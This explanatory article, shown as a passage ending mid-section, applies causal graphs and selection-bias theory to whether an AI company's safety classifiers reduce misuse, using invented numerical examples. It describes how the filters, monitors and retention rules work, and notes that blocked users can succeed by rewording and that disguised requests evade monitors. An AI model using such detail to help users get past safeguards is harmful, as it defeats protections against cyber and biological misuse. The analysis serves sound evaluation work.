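# Can a causal graph show from flagged logs whether an AI safety filter reduces misuse?

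## What a safety filter does, what it records and what is being asked

A safety filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It scores a conversation between a user and an AI model, then blocks it, reroutes it to another model or lets it pass. AI companies run safety filters because their strongest models can give real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and training a model to refuse such requests does not stop every determined user. Whether a filter reduces misuse is a causal question, because the answer depends on how much harmful help users would have obtained without it, which nobody can observe directly. Companies do have records, but the conversations they keep longest and review most closely are mostly those that a classifier, a monitor or a tester flagged.

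A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables may directly affect others. Given the graph, an analyst can work out whether a set of records is enough to calculate an effect. Two well-known tests for this are the back-door criterion and the front-door criterion. Applying either one to a safety filter requires attention to how the filter works, because each stage of its operation leaves different records.

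### One request through the filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. A small group of vetted partners received the same underlying model, with some of the filters lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The later versions, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, run the same kind of checks.

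Suppose a user pastes in the source code of a web server and asks Fable 5 for a working exploit. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is a language model. The two verdicts together determine whether to block. For analysis, we can combine them into one risk score R, with a block when R reaches a threshold t. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* states that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can raise R and trigger a block.

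The value of t is a policy choice. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely benign, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch. Anthropic's reasoning is that a filter that blocks many harmless requests near the threshold will miss fewer harmful ones beyond it. A block in the logs is therefore weak evidence of bad intent.

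In the Claude apps, a block on the exploit request sends it to a weaker model. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and still is for offensive cybersecurity, but biology requests now go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The API, which software developers use to call the model, by default returns a refusal with a reason and doesn't send the request to another model. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are never sent to a fallback model. All of these count as a block (B), the filter's action on one conversation, though they affect the user differently.

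A block can also come after many turns. On an exploit-writing benchmark, Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber filter flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns.

At launch, Anthropic said fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share depends heavily on the user and the task. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its own index. The launch figure is also out of date, because Anthropic has since changed the filters. At the end of June it added a classifier that stops one reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that narrowing the biology filter in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. In September Anthropic introduced a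 cyber filter with 60% fewer false positives. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, part of that reduction came from letting users search for software vulnerabilities, which the filter had previously stopped. An analyst who compares June with October is therefore comparing different filters and, to some extent, different rules about what help is allowed.

Slower monitors review conversations after they pass the filter. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that these monitors can be stronger than the real-time filter because they don't have to respond within moments. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one method, which summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for account-level problems. This method can catch an influence operation whose individual messages look innocent. A flag from one of these systems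 may lead to human review.

The last stage is action against the account: a warning, a suspension or a ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The total includes bans for breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, so it does not measure misuse. Misuse (Y) here means that the user obtains harmful help that the provider's policy forbids, which a ban or a block does not establish. Failed attempts belong in a separate count, so a filter that works perfectly could produce many blocks and no misuse.

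### What stays on record

How long a conversation survives depends on the customer's contract and on whether anything flagged it. The table gives Anthropic's arrangements.

| Customer | If nothing flags the conversation | If something does |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer plans | Text stays until the user deletes it, then leaves storage within 30 days | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 |
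| Businesses using Fable models under the standard rule | Text for 30 days | Text for longer than 30 days |
| Businesses with a legacy zero-retention agreement | Classifier result only | Classifier result, and text where the law or the fight against misuse requires it |
| Businesses using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Text in the customer's own cloud | Text in the customer's own cloud, plus an alert without prompts or responses |

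The consumer retention periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. They make flagged material overrepresented in the archive, increasingly so over time, because flagged text can be kept even after the user deletes it. The 30-day rule for businesses began with Fable 5 and applied even to organisations that previously had nothing stored. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot by default read what these organisations send, but a small set of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. An unflagged conversation may therefore be stored for a month and then deleted without anyone having judged whether it contained misuse. An analyst who wants a random sample of ordinary traffic has to draw it, and have permission to read it, within that month.

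For customers with zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the classifier results but generally doesn't store the prompts or answers. It can count how often R reached t, but it has no text from which to establish Y.

The rule was meant to help catch attacks that show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through, or may spread a job over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a provider cannot detect this if it analyses each exchange and discards it at once. But many regulated firms found it hard to use a model that came with retention. Anthropic announced a compromise in September 2026 and opened it as a public beta on 23 November. It keeps the text in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys.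 The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August 2026.

Under this arrangement, automated systems scan the stored conversations for patterns and create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case when they find one. The case contains no prompts or responses, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the conversations behind it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). This may well be worthwhile for privacy, but it means that any measurement of misuse depends on the judgments of many separate security teams, each with its own standards and perhaps some reluctance to report its own employees.

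### Three questions about one filter

"Does the filter reduce misuse?" can mean at least three things, and people easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. Potential outcomes help distinguish them. A potential outcome is what would happen under a stated condition, whether or not that condition occurred. Every effect is a contrast between two potential outcomes, and we can observe at most one of them in any single case.

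**The effect of switching the filter on upon total misuse.** Let F = 1 where the filter is enforcing and F = 0 where it is not, and let M(f) be the number of conversations in some period that would end in misuse if the provider set the filter to f for everybody. The effect is

M(F = 1) − M(F = 0).

This contrast matters most to a regulator or a company board. It includes people who never open a conversation because they have heard about the filter, and people who open six conversations because the first five failed. If the filter doesn't change the number of conversations, dividing the contrast by that number gives the change in the misuse rate.

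**The effect of one block upon that conversation.** For a single conversation the contrast is

Y(B = 1) − Y(B = 0),

where Y is 1 if the user obtains forbidden help and 0 if not. Analysts would usually average it over the conversations that the filter in fact blocked. It is zero for a harmless request, since no misuse would have followed either way. It can also be zero for a harmful one. A rerouted user still gets an answer, and the weaker model may be good enough: when Anthropic looked into a reported bypass of Fable 5 in June, it found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The bypass involved routine defensive work, so it was hardly a case of misuse, but the same thing could happen with a request that was.

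**The effect of a block upon the user's later conduct.** Let L(b) be the number of the same user's later conversations, over the next month say, that would end in misuse if the filter's action on the present one were b. The contrast is

L(B = 1) − L(B = 0).

The sign of this effect is not obvious. A blocked user may give up, or may learn roughly where the threshold lies and rephrase. Anthropic tells users on its help page that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. This is sensible advice for a nurse whose legitimate question was blocked, but someone attempting misuse can follow it too. The company also charges for certain requests that its filters refuse before any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks, so it evidently expects blocks to change what people do next.

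An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose that in one month with the filter off, 100 conversations would end in misuse, and none of those users would return to misuse the model again. When turned on, the filter blocks 80 of these conversations and 400 harmless ones. Ten of the 80 users still get what they wanted from the weaker model. Of the other 70, 25 start again with different wording and succeed.

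The blocks prevented 70 cases of misuse in the conversations where they occurred, or about 0.15 per block, but led to 25 later cases. Total misuse with the filter on is 55, made up of the 20 conversations it missed, another 10, and the 25 later cases. The filter therefore cut total misuse by 45. A company that counted only the 70 prevented cases would overstate the benefit by more than half. If 10 of the 20 users whom the filter missed had heard about it beforehand and stayed away, total misuse would fall to 45 and the filter's effect would grow to 55, even though the effects of the blocks would be unchanged.

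### Drawing the assumptions

Calculating any of these contrasts from records requires assumptions about how the records were produced. A causal graph makes those assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them. A simple graph for the safety filter has six variables.

Put intent (U) on the left. It stands for the user's purpose and skill, which no log records. One arrow runs from U to the risk score R, because people who want an exploit tend to write requests that score high. R and the filter setting F each send an arrow to the block B, since a block requires both a score of at least t and a filter that is enforcing. An arrow from B to misuse Y carries whatever the block prevents. A second arrow into Y comes straight from U, because a skilled and determined user is likelier to obtain harmful help whatever the filter does. At the bottom of the drawing sits S, which equals 1 when the conversation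 entered the reviewed log because a classifier, monitor or tester marked it. Three arrows point into S: from R, because high scores raise flags; from F, because an enforcing filter marks what it stops; and from Y, because a monitor may react to the answer that the user received. On one line, the drawing is

U → R → B → Y, with F → B, U → Y, R → S, F → S and Y → S.

Leaving an arrow out of the graph is a stronger claim than drawing one. No arrow points into F, and this means assuming that the provider did not choose where to enforce the filter based on who was asking. That assumption is wrong for customers whom Anthropic has vetted and exempted. There is also no arrow from F to U, so the graph cannot represent the ten users who heard about the filter and stayed away. The graph covers only one conversation, so the third question, about later conduct, requires a second copy for the next conversation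 and an arrow from the first block into it.

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An open path can create an association between the two variables. Whether a path is open depends on the variables between the two and on which of them the analyst holds fixed, either by comparing only conversations with the same value or because the data contain only one value. The arrows at each variable in between can form one of three patterns.

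In a *chain*, such as F → B → Y, the association between F and Y passes through B, so holding B fixed closes the path. An analyst who compared only unblocked conversations under the two settings of F would exclude the effect of blocking, which is how the filter works.

In a *fork*, such as R ← U → Y, one cause produces two effects. Here, intent (U) affects both the score (R) and misuse (Y), so high-scoring conversations would end in misuse more often even if nobody acted on the score. Holding U fixed would remove this confounding, but nobody recorded U.

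A *collider* has two arrows pointing into it, as B does in F → B ← R. Here the path is closed until someone holds the collider fixed. If the provider tosses a coin every hour to decide whether the filter enforces, F and R are independent. But they are related among unblocked conversations, because any unblocked conversation with a score above t must come from an hour when the filter was not enforcing. Holding fixed something that the collider affects has a similar, usually weaker, result.

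The general rule follows from these patterns. A path is closed if it contains a chain or fork whose middle variable the analyst holds fixed, or a collider that the analyst has left alone along with everything downstream of it. Otherwise it is open. (Textbooks usually write "blocked" for closed, which has nothing to do with a filter's block.)

By this rule, the only open path from F to Y in the graph is the chain through B. Every other path between them meets a collider at B or S. If the graph were right and the provider had recorded every conversation and its outcome, the difference in misuse rates between F = 1 and F = 0 would be the filter's effect on the misuse rate. The effect of B is harder to estimate, even with full records, because the path B ← R ← U → Y is open. The people most likely to succeed are also the most likely to be blocked. Holding R fixed closes that path, which is the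 idea behind the back-door formula. A flagged log contains only conversations with S = 1, so the collider S is fixed before any analysis. This opens the path F → S ← Y and causes a form of selection bias.

In causal graph notation, do(F = f) means setting the filter F to f by intervention, rather than observing that it was f. The probability of misuse given do(F = 1) is how likely misuse would be if the provider made the filter enforce everywhere, while the probability given F = 1 covers only the conversations where it happened to be enforcing. An effect is *identified* when the distribution of the recorded data and the stated assumptions would together determine a single value for it, given unlimited data. This doesn't depend on sample size, so a small experiment can identify an effect that an enormous log does not, although the experiment's estimate may be poor.

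Suppose a provider's filter is always on, and its log contains 1,000 blocked conversations, none of which ended in misuse. The blocks prevented 1,000 cases of misuse if every user was seeking a weapon and would have got useful help without the filter, but none if the users were all students and nurses whose questions fell inside the safety margin. The log would be identical in both cases, and a log a thousand times as long would have the same problem.

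## The case for adjustment when every conversation is recorded

If a filter is always on, an analyst has no unfiltered conversations for comparison. Suppose instead that the filter is active in only some conversations, and that the provider keeps every conversation with a correct label for whether it ended in misuse. This log is idealised, but it is the most favourable case for the adjustment view, which is that an analyst can recover the filter's effect by comparing conversations that are alike in the relevant ways.

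Filters suit the approach better than many medical treatments do. A doctor may choose a drug because of an impression that nobody writes down. A rule in the provider's software determines whether a filter enforces, and the provider can read that rule. If the rule uses only account age and a random draw, intent (U) can influence the filter setting (F) only through account age, which is in the log. An analyst can then point to the code to support the claim that adjusting for account age is enough.

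### The criterion and the formula

The general test comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defined a set of variables Z as satisfying the back-door criterion for the effect of F on Y when two conditions hold:

- Z closes every path between F and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into F.
- Z contains no descendant of F, meaning no variable that F affects, directly or through other variables.

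If both hold, the effect follows from the recorded data by the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(f)) = Σ_z P(y | f, z) P(z).

To adjust for z, an analyst takes the misuse rate under setting f within each group z, then averages those rates, weighting each by the group's share of all conversations. The crude rate P(y | f) also averages the group rates, but weights each by the group's share of conversations with setting f. The two sets of weights can be very different if the provider aims the filter at riskier accounts.

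Paths that start with an arrow into F are called "back doors". They link the filter to misuse through the provider's reasons for switching it on, and they would create an association even if the filter did nothing. Once Z closes them all, the remaining association runs forward from F and is the filter's effect. Z must not include descendants of F, because holding one fixed can remove part of that effect or open a previously closed path through a collider.

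### A filter that seems to raise misuse

In this invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 conversations, 200,000 from new accounts and 800,000 from old ones. It expects more misuse from new accounts, so it runs the filter on 80% of their conversations and 20% of the rest. "Filter on" means F = 1, whether or not the filter blocked anything.

| Accounts | Filter on: conversations | Filter on: misuse | Filter off: conversations | Filter off: misuse |
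|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 160,000 | 1,600 (1%) | 40,000 | 800 (2%) |
| Old | 160,000 | 160 (0.1%) | 640,000 | 1,280 (0.2%) |
| All | 320,000 | 1,760 (0.55%) | 680,000 | 2,080 (0.31%) |

The filter halves misuse among both new and old accounts. In the bottom row, misuse is still 1.8 times as common in filtered conversations as in unfiltered ones, because new accounts misuse the model ten times as often as old ones and supply half of the filtered conversations but only 6% of the unfiltered ones.

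The adjustment formula gives both settings the same mix of accounts, 20% new and 80% old:

- With the filter on everywhere: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%.
- With the filter off everywhere: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%.

That is 2,800 cases of misuse against 5,600, so the filter halves the total.

Adjustment under this rule doesn't require a record of intent, which the log lacks. People who plan misuse may well prefer new accounts, which creates the path F ← account age ← U → Y. Account age is the middle variable in a chain on that path, so holding it fixed closes the path, however strongly intent affects misuse.

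The calculation also relies on assumptions that the graph does not cover. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) lists four assumptions behind this kind of adjustment: exchangeability, accurate measurement, overlap, and consistency. The back-door criterion addresses exchangeability, which means that the filtered and unfiltered conversations in a group would have had the same misuse rate under the same setting. Consistency requires that "filter on" mean the same thing in the data as in the question. This is doubtful if a block reroutes some users to a weaker model and refuses others. Consistency also fails if people who meet the filter on a new account move to an old one that it doesn't cover, because they couldn't do that if the filter covered everyone.

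### Intent that account age does not capture

In practice, the filter is often not assigned at random within each account type. Anthropic lifts some filters for vetted partners, and a determined user may look for a product where the filter isn't enforcing. An arrow then runs directly from intent (U) to F, and the path F ← U → Y stays open even among accounts of the same age.

This would not be visible in the log. The misuse rates in the table could arise even if the filter did nothing. Suppose only determined users ever obtain forbidden help, and they succeed in 20% of their conversations whether or not the filter enforces. Among new accounts, they make up 5% of filtered conversations and 10% of unfiltered ones. Among old accounts, the shares are 0.5% and 1%. Multiplying each share by 20% gives exactly the misuse rates in the table.

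Since data alone cannot exclude such a case, a sensitivity analysis asks how strong the hidden factor would have to be. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, traces the approach to a dispute about smoking. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, and in 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how powerful that gene would need to be. For the filter, the calculation uses two numbers, both within accounts of the same age:

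- *a* is how many times as common determined users are in unfiltered conversations as in filtered ones.
- *b* is how many times as likely a determined user is as anyone else to obtain forbidden help.

If the filter had no effect, confounding of this strength could make the unfiltered misuse rate at most ab / (a + b − 1) times the filtered one. The rate in the example is twice as high. The *E-value* is the value that *a* and *b* would both need to reach, if they were equal, to account for an observed ratio RR:

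E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

With RR = 2, this gives 2 + √2, or about 3.41. If one of the two numbers is smaller than that, the other must be larger, and neither can be below 2. For comparison, Ding calculates an E-value of 20.95 for smoking and lung cancer from a 1958 study in which smokers had 10.73 times the risk.

An E-value of 3.41 should give little reassurance here. The hidden factor is intent, and someone who wants a working exploit is surely far more than 3.41 times as likely to get one as someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. If *b* is 100, *a* needs to be only 2.02 to explain away the result. The E-value sets *a* and *b* equal, but for a safety filter we can be confident that one of them is large.

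It is therefore more useful to investigate *a*, which the provider can do by looking at how conversations came to be filtered. Even a rough upper limit on *a* helps, because the bound ab / (a + b − 1) is always below *a*. If determined users are at most 1.5 times as common in unfiltered conversations as in filtered ones, the filter still cuts misuse by at least a quarter, no matter how large *b* is. A provider that aims the filter at accounts its staff find suspicious will have more determined users in the filtered group, and the adjusted estimate will then understate the benefit.

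### Variables the filter itself affects

An analyst worried about intent will want to adjust for anything in the log that might indicate it. The text of the request is an obvious candidate, though Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. Behaviour later in the conversation can seem more revealing, because someone who rewords a request five times probably wants the answer badly.

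But the filter causes users to reword their requests. In another invented case, the provider tosses a coin for each conversation to decide whether the filter is on, so the two groups are alike and need no adjustment.

| | Filter on: conversations | Filter on: misuse | Filter off: conversations | Filter off: misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reworded the request | 1,000 | 90 (9%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
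| User did not | 9,000 | 10 (0.11%) | 9,900 | 160 (1.62%) |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 10,000 | 200 (2%) |

The bottom row correctly shows that the filter halves misuse. If the analyst adjusts for rewording, which occurs in 5.5% of all conversations, the misuse rates become 0.60% with the filter on and 3.73% with it off, and the filter appears to cut misuse by 84%. This adjustment makes the filter look much better than it is because it compares different groups of people. When the filter is on, many of those who reword are students and nurses whose harmless questions it blocked, but when it is off, they are mostly people whose requests the model itself had refused.

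Flags (S) are unsuitable for the same reason. Adjusting for them in a complete log opens the same collider path as keeping only the flagged conversations. Other descendants of F include whether a block occurred, which model answered, how long the conversation lasted and whether the user later lost the account. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) describes a similar mistake in wage research. A college degree affects a person's occupation, and unrecorded traits affect both occupation and pay. Comparing graduates with non-graduates in the same occupation therefore adds a bias that a comparison across all occupations would not have.

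Account age can cause this problem too. A user who is banned may return with a new account, so last month's filter can affect this month's account age. The safe course is to record each person's account age as it was before the provider assigned the filter, though this is hard when someone returns under a different name.

Adjusting for a variable can also cause bias even when the filter had no influence on that variable. Suppose a customer's contract determines both whether the filter enforces (F) and how closely the provider monitored the account last year. Closer monitoring and bad intent (U) both produce more warnings, so a past warning is a collider on the path F ← contract → warning ← U → Y. Adjusting for the warning opens this path, and adjusting for the contract as well closes it again. But if the provider had used warnings to decide where the filter enforces, leaving them out would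 be a mistake. Hünermund and Bareinboim conclude from similar graphs that adjusting for every available covariate is neither necessary nor sufficient.

### A fixed threshold leaves no one to compare

The back-door criterion also appears to answer the question about a single block. Suppose the filter enforces in every conversation and issues a block (B) exactly when the risk score (R) reaches the threshold t. Holding R fixed closes every back-door path from B to Y, and R is not a descendant of B, so adjusting for R satisfies the criterion. Conversations with the same score all get the same treatment, so hidden intent cannot affect which of them are blocked.

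That is also why the calculation fails. The formula for misuse without blocks is

P(y | do(B = 0)) = Σ_r P(y | B = 0, r) P(r).

The adjustment formula for misuse under do(B = 0) requires the misuse rate among unblocked conversations at every score of t or more. The filter blocks all conversations with those scores, so the rate is zero divided by zero. The formula for do(B = 1) has the same problem at every score below t, where no conversations are blocked. Overlap requires each kind of conversation to have some chance of being blocked and some chance of passing, but here the chance of a block is always 0 or 1. Ding notes that with any fixed cutoff, the assumption of no hidden confounding holds automatically and overlap fails by definition. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, call a sharp cutoff "an extreme case of lack of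 common support".

The graph can pass a test that the data fail because an arrow from R to B means only that the score may affect the block. The arrow is the same whether a high score makes a block slightly more likely or certain. Pearl's definition of an identifiable effect covers only positive distributions, in which every combination of values has some probability. A fixed threshold rules out half of the combinations of R and B, so Pearl's theorem does not guarantee that the effect is identifiable in that case.

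An analyst can check overlap by counting the blocked and unblocked conversations at each score. A regression can hide a lack of overlap from anyone who skips this step. Labrecque gives the example of a programme meant to reduce newborn deaths, which only some large specialist ("tertiary") hospitals have adopted. Deaths in tertiary hospitals are 2.3 per 1,000 with or without the programme. A regression that adjusts for hospital type therefore reports an effect of zero, which a reader would take to apply to all hospitals, although the data can't show the programme's effect in non-tertiary ones.

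When the filter blocks every conversation with a risk score above t, the regression has to estimate what would have happened without a block by extrapolating from lower scores. For example, t might be 80 out of 100, with misuse in unblocked conversations at 0.1% for a score of 50, 0.2% for 60 and 0.4% for 70. A straight line fitted to these points predicts about 0.7% misuse at a score of 90, while a curve that doubles every ten points predicts 1.6%. The estimated benefit of a block at 90 is therefore more than twice as large with the second curve, and the log contains no unblocked conversations at that score to test either prediction. Regression discontinuity designs compare conversations just above and just below t, which may be similar enough for a fair comparison, but they estimate the effect only near the threshold.

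An analyst may also find overlap that doesn't help. Fable 5's filter uses a probe and then a second classifier, so two conversations with the same probe score can end differently. If the analyst adjusts for the probe score alone, both blocked and unblocked conversations appear at many scores. The comparison is still confounded, because the second classifier's verdict separates them, and that verdict depends on the text and so on the user's intent. Adjusting for the verdict as well removes the confounding but also the overlap.

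The same trade-off appears in milder form with ordinary covariates. Recording more about each unit makes hidden confounding less plausible, but it also makes treatment more predictable. Ding cites work by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues on this tension. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an account define 1,048,576 groups, more than the number of conversations in the account-age example. Many groups would contain only filtered or only unfiltered conversations. Analysts often drop such groups, but the answer then applies only to the remaining conversations.

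Adjustment can fail completely when coverage depends on account age. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from using a known distillation technique, which is to edit the model's earlier context while keeping the record of its thinking. It left existing accounts unrestricted for the time being. Account age fully determined who faced the restriction, so adjusting for age cannot give the restriction's effect, because there are no accounts of the same age with and without the restriction to compare.

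Variation in F fills the gap. In the account-age example, a conversation that scores 90 is blocked where the filter enforces and passes where it doesn't, so there are both blocked and unblocked conversations at the same score. To learn how blocking affected the conversations that were blocked, an analyst needs this variation only at scores of t or more, so nobody has to block harmless requests at the bottom of the scale.

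### When the filter changes on launch day

Providers often change a filter for everyone at once. The calendar date then confounds a comparison of misuse before and after the change, as account age did earlier. The date determines the filter setting and is related to misuse through everything else that changes over time. Adjusting for the date would close that path, but overlap fails, as it does at a fixed threshold, because on any given day the new filter covers everyone or no one.

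Comparing different days therefore means assuming that nothing else relevant changed between them, which is especially doubtful around a launch. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with its filters already on, so there was no earlier period of public use without them. Anthropic suspended it three days later because of US export controls and restored access on 1 July with the new classifier against the reported bypass. Comparing June with July would be a poor natural experiment, partly because the June period is only a few days of launch week. In July, many subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after 7 July they needed usage credits. Anthropic also announced a programme inviting security researchers to submit ways around the cyber filter, so attempted bypasses could easily have risen just as the better classifier arrived.

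September was harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists much of what changed with Fable 5.1. The model was more capable, so a successful misuser could get more from it. Typical work cost about 25% less, which might bring more attempts. Eligible business customers could go back to having nothing stored, so the records changed too. Searches for software vulnerabilities were now permitted, so the measured misuse rate could fall even if every user behaved as before. The drop in the cyber filter's interventions doesn't show whether misuse rose or fell, because it counts only what the filter does.

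The August change to the biology filter is a better candidate because Anthropic made it without releasing a new model. But Anthropic published a figure for fallbacks, not misuse, and the announcement gave people with biology questions a reason to come back.

Companies face similar problems when they try to learn whether a better model makes people use it more. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, Tribbia (2026) points out that marketing, press coverage and seasonal demand all shift around a launch, and that there is no control group if everyone gets the new version at once. Tribbia proposes comparing people who use the same version for different tasks. If coding improved more than creative writing, programmers received a bigger improvement than novelists did. In simulated data on 100,000 users over 26 weeks, this method recovered 87% of the true effect when it used each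 person's mix of tasks from before the launch, but only 62% when it used the mix from afterwards. People may move towards the tasks that improved, so the later mix is partly a result of the launch, much as rewording is partly a result of the filter.

An analyst could adapt this to the August change by comparing accounts that had done a lot of biology with accounts that had done little. The comparison would assume that, without the change, misuse would have followed the same trend in both groups. It would also need a sound measure of earlier biology use. July is a poor month for measuring this because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so people with such questions had good reason to go elsewhere. The measure would have to come from the accounts' use of older models before 9 June.

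## What changes when only flagged conversations are recorded

The calculations so far used a complete log. Suppose the analyst receives only flagged conversations, those with S = 1. Every rate calculated from this log is then a rate among flagged conversations. The adjustment formula requires P(y | f), but the log gives P(y | f, S = 1), which can be very different.

The same problem arises in road safety. Hünermund and Bareinboim mention a study that estimates how well seatbelts and airbags work from a sample of fatal crashes. If seatbelts save everyone in a crash, it never enters the sample, so the data lack the cases in which seatbelts worked best. A filter's log has the opposite gap, because it contains nearly every conversation in which the filter acted and few in which someone got past it.

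### A randomised filter with a flagged log

Suppose a provider tosses a coin for each conversation to decide whether the filter enforces, and each arm has 500,000 conversations. The user seeks forbidden help in 5,000 conversations in each arm. Monitors also flag some harmless conversations, which the table leaves out.

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious conversations | 5,000 | 5,000 |
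| Successful misuse | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Failed attempts | 2,000 | 4,000 (all blocked) |
| Flagged successes | 2,700 | 100 |
| Flagged failures | 200 | 4,000 |
| All flagged | 2,900 | 4,100 |

The filter cuts misuse by 67%, from 3,000 cases to 1,000. An analyst who has only the last three rows could report a 41% rise in flagged conversations, which would suggest that the filter attracts misuse, or a 96% fall in flagged successes, which would make it look almost perfect.

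Turning the filter on increases the number of flagged conversations because every failed misuse attempt is then a block, and every block is flagged and logged. Without the filter, attempts fail when the model refuses or the user gives up, and monitors flag only a tenth of those failures.

The 96% fall in flagged successes combines a real drop in misuse with a drop in detection. Monitors flag 90% of successes when the filter is off and 10% when it is on. This drop in detection is plausible, since a request that gets past an enforcing filter probably looks harmless, and a monitor that reads the same text may miss it too. With arms of equal size, the fall in flagged successes matches the fall in actual successes only if monitors flag the same share in both arms. If they had flagged 90% in both, flagged successes would have fallen from 2,700 to 900, the true fall of 67%.

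A filter that prevents nothing could also appear to reduce misuse in this log. Suppose it only led users to disguise their requests, so that 3,000 attempts succeeded in each arm but detection still fell from 90% to 10%. Flagged successes would drop from 2,700 to 300, an apparent 89% improvement.

The coin toss makes the two arms alike when the conversations start, but it does not prevent any of this, because the log depends on what happens afterwards. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, describe two ways in which selection then distorts the comparison. One is the open collider path F → S ← Y. The other arises because misuse (Y) is a collider, affected by both the filter and intent (U), and S is a descendant of Y. Holding S fixed therefore links the filter to intent, even if the filter has no direct influence on flagging.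 People who succeed against an enforcing filter tend to be more skilled than those who succeed without one, so the flagged successes in the two arms come from different kinds of user.

### When the log alone is enough

Some selected logs do give the right answer. Bareinboim and colleagues call P(y | x) *recoverable* if any two situations that fit the graph and produce the same selected data must also have the same P(y | x). They prove that P(y | x) is recoverable from selected data alone exactly when S is independent of Y given X. For the filter, X is the setting F. If the condition holds, the misuse rate in the log at each setting is the true rate at that setting:

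P(y | f) = P(y | f, S = 1).

The condition allows the filter to affect which conversations the provider keeps. Suppose the provider ignored content and kept one in 100 conversations from the arm with the filter off and one in ten from the arm with it on. The log would hold about 30 cases of misuse among 5,000 unfiltered conversations and 100 among 50,000 filtered ones. The filtered arm would have more than three times as many logged cases, but the misuse rates calculated from the log, 0.6% without the filter and 0.2% with it, would still be correct.

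The theorem also rules out any alternative method when the condition fails. The proof constructs two situations that produce the same log but have different misuse rates. For example, suppose 90% of the flagged attempts in one arm succeeded. This could happen because 90% of all attempts succeed and monitors flag at random, or because only half succeed and monitors flag 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Collecting more of the same data would never distinguish the two.

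In the base graph, an arrow runs from Y to S. Holding F fixed does not block this direct arrow, so the condition fails. Hünermund and Bareinboim conclude more generally that analysts cannot recover causal effects from selected data when the outcome directly affects selection, unless they make stronger assumptions about the form of the relationships.

Removing that arrow would not be enough. If monitors saw only the risk score (R) and not the answer, the path S ← R ← U → Y would remain open, so flagged conversations would still have more misuse than the rest.

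Stronger assumptions can make up for the missing records. The economist James Heckman's correction for selection bias assumes that the relationships are linear and the unrecorded influences are normally distributed. Other methods require the probability that each case enters the data. A provider would have trouble justifying either approach here, because nobody knows the shape of the relationship between skill and detection, and the probability of a flag is hardest to estimate for the successful misuse that monitors miss.

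### Adding data from all traffic

A provider may know some facts about its traffic as a whole even if it reviews only flagged conversations. Bareinboim and colleagues extend the back-door criterion to use such facts. Their *selection-backdoor criterion* concerns a set of variables Z, some of which the filter may affect. It has four conditions:

- The variables in Z that F does not affect close every back-door path from F to Y.
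- F and those variables together close every path between Y and the variables in Z that F does affect.
- F and all of Z together close every path between S and Y.
- The log records F, Y and Z, and outside data give the distribution of Z among all conversations.

When all four hold, the effect follows from

P(y | do(f)) = Σ_z P(y | f, z, S = 1) P(z).

The misuse rates come from the flagged log. The weights P(z) come from outside data on all traffic, and those data do not need to record the filter setting.

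The base graph fails the third condition for every choice of Z, again because of the arrow from Y to S. But the formula would work if monitors saw only the risk score. Z could then be R, which F does not affect. The coin toss leaves no back-door path, and holding F and R fixed closes every path between S and Y. Anthropic's probe screens all traffic, so a provider with a similar system could know how scores are distributed even among conversations that nobody reviewed.

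We can apply the formula by dividing the 500,000 conversations in each arm into high and low scores. The rates below again give totals of 3,000 cases of misuse without the filter and 1,000 with it.

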